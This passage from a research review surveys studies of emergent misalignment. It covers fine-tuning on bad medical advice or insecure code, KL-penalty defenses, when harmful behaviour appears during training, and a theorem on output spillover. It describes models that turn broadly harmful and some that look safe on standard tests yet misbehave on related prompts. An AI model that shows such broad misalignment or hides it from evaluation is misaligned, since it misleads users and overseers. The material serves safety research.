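A penalty on function distance did separate them. The researchers had GPT-4o write parallel examples in other domains, such as finance, and trained the model to minimize

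loss on bad medical advice + β · (KL divergence from the original model on the other domains),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general questions.

A narrow solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. To investigate why, the researchers trained three pairs of narrow and general solutions, each changing a single layer of the 48-layer model. Two pairs used LoRA adapters, one of rank 1 and one of rank 32. The third used a steering vector, a single trained vector added to the layer's output on every input.

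| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Bad medical advice only | The same, plus the KL penalty |
| Length of the weight change at its best scale | Shorter | Typically longer |
| Training loss at that scale | Lower | Higher |
| Effect of noise on the loss | Smaller | Larger |
| KL from the original model | About twice as large | Smaller |

To get the second and third rows, they multiplied each finished weight change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical data at every length. For the noise test, they replaced the weight change w with

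w′ = √(1 − ε²)·w + ε·u,

where u is at right angles to w. If u is as long as w, this turns the change without altering its length. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

Ordinary training therefore found the solution that was closer to the starting model in weights but farther from it in behavior. For this pair of solutions, the claim that training finds nearby solutions is true when distance is measured in weights, but that is no reason to expect the model's behavior to stay close to the original.

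The general model's larger KL on general questions is unsurprising, because the penalty kept the narrow model's outputs from changing much on similar inputs. But the general model's KL was also about twice as large on medical questions, where both models gave bad advice. Soligo and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have left the model with a direction for misalignment that is unusually effective at changing outputs. In Shiromani's terms, that direction would have high leverage.

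The difference in training loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the general model was trained to minimize only the medical loss, while the narrow model's objective included a second term. If both runs had found the minimum of their own objective, the narrow model's medical loss could not have been lower than the general model's. The set-up does not guarantee the differences in length and resistance to noise.

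A score of 0% on the general questions can also be misleading. With a weaker penalty, some models scored 0% but became broadly harmful when the researchers scaled up the weight change, so training had moved the weights a small distance in a direction that causes broad harm. Scaling up had no such effect with the stronger penalties used in the comparison above. Even so, the score covers only a fixed set of questions, and later experiments found that models trained on a mixture of harmful and benign data can look safe on standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful examples.

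### Why a broader change could fit better

One commenter on these results accepted that "be evil" might be simpler to learn than "be normal, except give bad medical advice", but was surprised that the simpler policy also did better at giving bad medical advice.

The researchers' tentative answer was that a narrow model needs something like an internal test for whether a question is medical, and the loss punishes rare failures of this test severely. Suppose the narrow model gives the next word of the bad advice a probability of 50% when the test works and 0.1% when it fails, which happens 2% of the time. Its average loss is

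0.98 · (−ln 0.5) + 0.02 · (−ln 0.001) ≈ 0.82.

A general model that always gives the right word a probability of 45% has a loss of 0.80. That is slightly better than the narrow model's loss, even though the narrow model gives the right word a higher probability on average (49%).

The commenter doubted this explanation because language models recognize medical questions easily and could treat unclear ones as medical by default. That would produce some bad advice on borderline questions, but it wouldn't lead a model to say it would invite Hitler to dinner. The researchers had not measured how the loss was spread over individual words, so the explanation remains untested.

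Others thought the preference for a general solution was less mysterious. One commenter pointed out that GPT-4o had written the harmful data under the same short instruction to be subtly misaligned. A model can reproduce such data by learning the instructed behavior, which is simpler than also learning when to apply it. In the commenter's experience, changing a model's personality also takes less data and training than teaching it an arbitrary conditional rule.

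Another suggestion was that a complicated policy takes longer to get past a poor early version, so a simpler one improves faster during training. If so, longer training might close part of the gap in loss. None of these suggestions explains why pretraining would make general misalignment so easy to represent, which Soligo and colleagues also leave open.

### Leaving the narrow solution

Soligo and colleagues then removed the penalty from the narrow models and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters went back to the general solution.

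Some movement was expected, since the narrow solution minimized a different objective, but the models could have settled at another narrow solution with a slightly lower loss. Instead they became broadly harmful, which shows that small, locally favored steps lead from the narrow solution to the broad one. A commenter had asked whether a barrier of high loss separates the two. This suggests that there is no high barrier along the route training took, although the loss may still rise on the straight line between them.

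Conversely, adding the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution eventually produced a narrow one. In both directions, the final solution depended more on the training objective than on the starting point.

Experiments of this kind can be sensitive to superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length explained most of why a few good examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The study retrained models on good answers rather than removing a penalty, so it doesn't contradict the return to the general solution. However, the speed of any such reversal is hard to interpret without checking response length.

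Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, independently tested a KL penalty, but measured it on the harmful training data. The table shows the share of harmful answers a 7-billion-weight Qwen model gave to general questions and to new questions from the training domain.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, with penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, with penalty |
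|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed 90–92% of the harmful answers on general questions and 31–62% of those in the training domain, so it had the most effect on questions where the KL was not measured. This fits the finding that the general solution has a larger KL than the narrow one on medical questions too, since a penalty measured only on those questions would favor the narrow solution.

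A penalty on the training inputs also hinders learning in general. When Kaczér and colleagues trained models to simplify algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy, but fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0–1%. On questions in Faroese, however, the model trained with the penalty did slightly better than the model trained without it.

The choice of penalty also matters. For medical advice, penalizing the L2 distance between hidden activations hardly changed the result, and 20.2% of answers to general questions were harmful. Mixing in 5% of benign examples worked much better when the examples were ones to which misaligned models assigned especially low probability. This lowered the rate of harmful answers to 1.5% on general questions and left it at 52.4% on medical ones. So data alone can steer training close to a narrow solution if the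 data distinguish it well enough from the general one. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

### When the change appears

The endpoints don't show when during fine-tuning the outputs change. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, developed a way to find sudden changes without choosing a behavior to look for in advance. For each moment in training, they take a few checkpoints from just before it and a few from just after, and sample texts from both groups. They then calculate how well an ideal classifier could tell which group a text came from:

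D = average of (2P − 1),

where P is the probability that this classifier gives to the correct group. D is 0 if the two groups write the same texts equally often and 1 if they never write the same text. For example, if a model answers "yes" half the time before a certain step and 90% of the time after it, D is about 0.19. A peak in D marks a moment of rapid change.

Arnold and colleagues applied the same measure to the weights of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, by treating each layer's weights as a histogram. One layer's histogram changed quickly around step 80,000, at about the same time as the outputs. But the weights also changed rapidly around steps 20,000, 40,000 and 50,000, without lasting changes in the outputs. Around steps 20,000 and 40,000, the answers to some short prompts changed at a single checkpoint and then changed back.

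Histograms don't measure how far individual weights move, so they can miss large movements. Shuffling all the weights in a layer leaves its histogram the same, although it moves the weights far and would normally ruin the network. The match around step 80,000 may therefore be a coincidence.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) later used this approach to study fine-tuning on harmful data. They also had a language model score the outputs for qualities described in plain English, such as alignment and verbosity, and estimated how much of the total change each quality captured. They found that behavior changed most after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights.

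Schreiber and Goldstein looked directly for the onset of harmful behavior. They trained LoRA adapters on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each checkpoint with one trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe. Only two of the 12 open models became significantly more harmful with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights.

In the seven runs where the effect appeared, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40. The model's answers to unrelated questions then quickly became more harmful, while its performance on the task could change only a little more. As in grokking, behavior on the training task changed first and behavior on other inputs changed later.

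Training on bad medical advice gave a different result. All 12 models became more harmful on the general test, and on average they had learned only 38.6% of the task when the change was first detected. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to overlap between the medical data and their test, which includes questions about human safety. A test with 720 answers per model misses small effects, so models with "no significant misalignment" may still have changed, and the results show only when the change became detectable.

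These results suggest that stopping early can prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* is less encouraging. It tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved general alignment while keeping training loss similar or lower. The two findings are compatible, because a model can score almost perfectly on a task while its loss is still falling, and much of the harm could come from that last stage of fitting. Different kinds of misbehavior can also appear at different times. *Emergent Misalignment*, which tested a small Qwen model at every checkpoint, found that hallucination spiked early in medical fine-tuning.

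### A correction that shifts another answer

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) calculates how much a random update would overlap with the directions in weight space that safe behavior depends on, and finds that real fine-tuning systematically departs from this prediction. If safe behavior depended on 1,000 directions among a billion weights, for example, a random update would have on average only a millionth of its squared length along them. Such a small overlap would suggest that a large model has room to change one behavior without affecting the rest.

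A linear model with two weights shows how training differs from a random update. Let f(x) = θ·x. The training input is x₁ = (1, 0), where the output is too low by 1. The test input x₂ = (0.5, 0.87) also has length 1 and is at 60 degrees to x₁. With squared error, every gradient step moves the weights along x₁, so training ends with the weight change (1, 0). This corrects the training output and raises the test output by x₁·x₂ = cos 60° = 0.5.

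Another correction, (1, −0.58), raises the training output by the same 1 but leaves the test output unchanged. The table compares the two corrections and shows what happens when both inputs are ten times as long and the error is still 1.

| | Found by training | Narrow correction | Found by training, inputs 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | (1, 0) | (1, −0.58) | (0.1, 0) |
| Weight distance | 1 | 1.15 | 0.1 |
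| Shift on the training input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift on the test input | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With longer inputs, the weights move a tenth as far, but the test output shifts just as much. Correcting an error of 1 on the training input x₁ shifts the output on the test input x₂ by k(x₁, x₂)/k(x₁, x₁), where k is the neural tangent kernel. Rescaling all the inputs by the same factor doesn't change this ratio. A small weight distance is therefore no evidence that the test output stayed the same.

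The narrow correction is 15% longer than the one training finds, much as the narrow medical solution was typically longer than the general one. Training would find the narrow correction if the loss also penalized changes to the output on x₂, which is the role of the KL penalty. Both corrections in the linear model fit the training example exactly, so training that started from the narrow one would stay there. The medical models, however, left their narrow solution, so a difference in length alone can't explain their return to the general one.

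### The overlap theorem

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, extended the linear argument to nonlinear models trained in the lazy regime. They proved that, under certain conditions, correcting a few examples must change the outputs on other inputs by a minimum amount.

The theorem compares two objects, both computed at the weights where fine-tuning starts. The first is the set of directions the new examples use, made up of all combinations of their derivative vectors. A derivative vector lists how an output changes with each weight. The second is the matrix K, the average of JᵀJ over the other inputs, which fine-tuning was not supposed to affect. K gives the sensitivity of the outputs on those inputs to small weight changes.

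The overlap γ is the smallest change that a step of length 1 can cause on those other inputs while staying within the directions the new examples use:

γ² = smallest value of vᵀKv, over all such steps v.

If γ is large, every one of these steps substantially affects the other inputs, but if γ is zero, at least one of the steps has no first-order effect on them.

Let r be the length of the list of starting errors on the new examples, and σ the largest change in their outputs that a step of length 1 can cause. With outputs on their ordinary scale, the theorem states that

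½ · (function distance)² ≥ c · (γ·r/σ)²,

where the function distance is the L2 distance on the other inputs and c is a fixed constant. In the 60-degree example, r = 1, σ = 1 and γ = 0.5. With inputs ten times as long, σ = 10 and γ = 5, so the bound is the same.

The proof turns the usual use of lazy training around. Theorists normally use small weight movement to show that training is well behaved, but Awasthi and colleagues use it to show that a side effect is unavoidable:

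1. Correcting errors of total length r requires the weights to move at least r/(2σ), because no step changes the outputs on the new examples much faster than σ.
2. Each gradient step is a combination of the new examples' current derivative vectors. Since the weights stay close to where they started, those vectors hardly change, and nearly all the movement stays within the original directions.
3. Every step in those directions changes the outputs on the other inputs at a rate of at least γ.
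4. The remaining errors, from the curvature of the model and from movement outside the original directions, grow with the square of r. If r is small enough, they can't cancel the change.

Weight distance matters here only as a condition of the proof, which requires it to be small. Rescaling the model to make the distance even smaller doesn't remove the effect.

The theorem assumes that the number of new examples times the number of outputs is far smaller than the number of weights, and that the derivative vectors are clearly independent of one another. Training must use gradient descent on squared error, with small steps, until the errors are gone. The model must be smooth enough that its derivatives change slowly near the starting weights, and the starting errors must be small relative to that smoothness. The theorem doesn't require infinite width or a particular architecture.

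The bound also weakens as the number of new examples grows, because γ describes the direction with the least effect. Two training examples usually span two directions, but a single test input with one output can respond to only one of them, so γ is zero. The lower bound on the change is then zero, even if the actual change is large.

Most of these conditions fail in the experiments on bad medical advice. Language models train on cross-entropy and have one output for every token in their vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 6,000 answers of 100 tokens each involve 60 billion outputs, more than the number of weights in most of the models tested. The theorem also concerns only the size of the change, not whether the new answers are harmful. Awasthi and colleagues present it as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment and say that it needs more detailed study in real language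 models.

### Experiments on overlap

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small models with two populations of inputs, A and B. They trained a model on 5,000 examples from both. Then they changed the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned the model on those, and measured how much its outputs changed on 1,000 inputs from B. They repeated each condition 40 times.

In one set of experiments, the inputs from each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions A and B shared. The table gives the average squared change on B after fine-tuning on 32 examples from A.

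| Model | No shared directions | All six shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention layer with a small network on top | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

The change in outputs on B grew with the overlap between A and B, by a factor of about 60 in the linear model and 24 in the other. Penalizing movement away from the starting weights substantially reduced the weight distance, but the outputs on B still changed a lot when A and B shared many directions.

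In another set, A and B had the same average, but B's inputs were more spread out and so lay farther from the new examples. The outputs on B changed more as this distance grew. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that closeness in input space can't explain the effect. At least for the linear model, this result is less surprising than it sounds, because lengthening an input increases any change in its output by the same factor. But it does show that being far from the new examples doesn't guarantee that an input's output will change little.

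These experiments used Adam for 50 steps, whereas the theorem is about plain gradient descent run until the errors vanish. They show that the pattern holds somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof, but they don't test the bound itself.

### Predicting which questions change

If overlap matters in language models too, it should be possible to predict which questions fine-tuning will affect before doing it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on 12 combinations of six models and four harmful datasets. They ran each original model on 822 prompts from real users and recorded its activations in a middle layer. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between each prompt's activation and the average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another language model scored how evil the answers were.

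The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The method averages scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reports the layer with the strongest correlation, so individual answers are probably harder to predict than −0.73 suggests. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to answer harmfully, but open-endedness couldn't explain the pattern for insecure code.

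Li and colleagues measured angles between activations, while Awasthi and colleagues varied the distance between raw inputs, which may be why their findings about closeness seem to conflict. For the weights of a final linear layer, the tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their activations, so the angle between activations plays the same role as the 60-degree angle in the linear example. But Li and colleagues didn't measure derivatives, and activations from a middle layer are only a rough substitute for them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports that overlap between the activations on training and test prompts can explain differences in alignment after fine-tuning.

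Li and colleagues found that the form of the training data can have a large effect by itself. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the meaning. On average, training on the code versions led to about half as many misaligned answers as training on the advice versions. The standard test questions are conversational, so their form is closer to advice than to code.

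Their results also suggest that there may not be a single general solution, since two models can count as broadly misaligned on the same questions because of different internal changes. Earlier work had found that training on different harmful datasets shifts models' activations in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.77. The cosine between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, so they were nearly perpendicular. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made the model more harmful.
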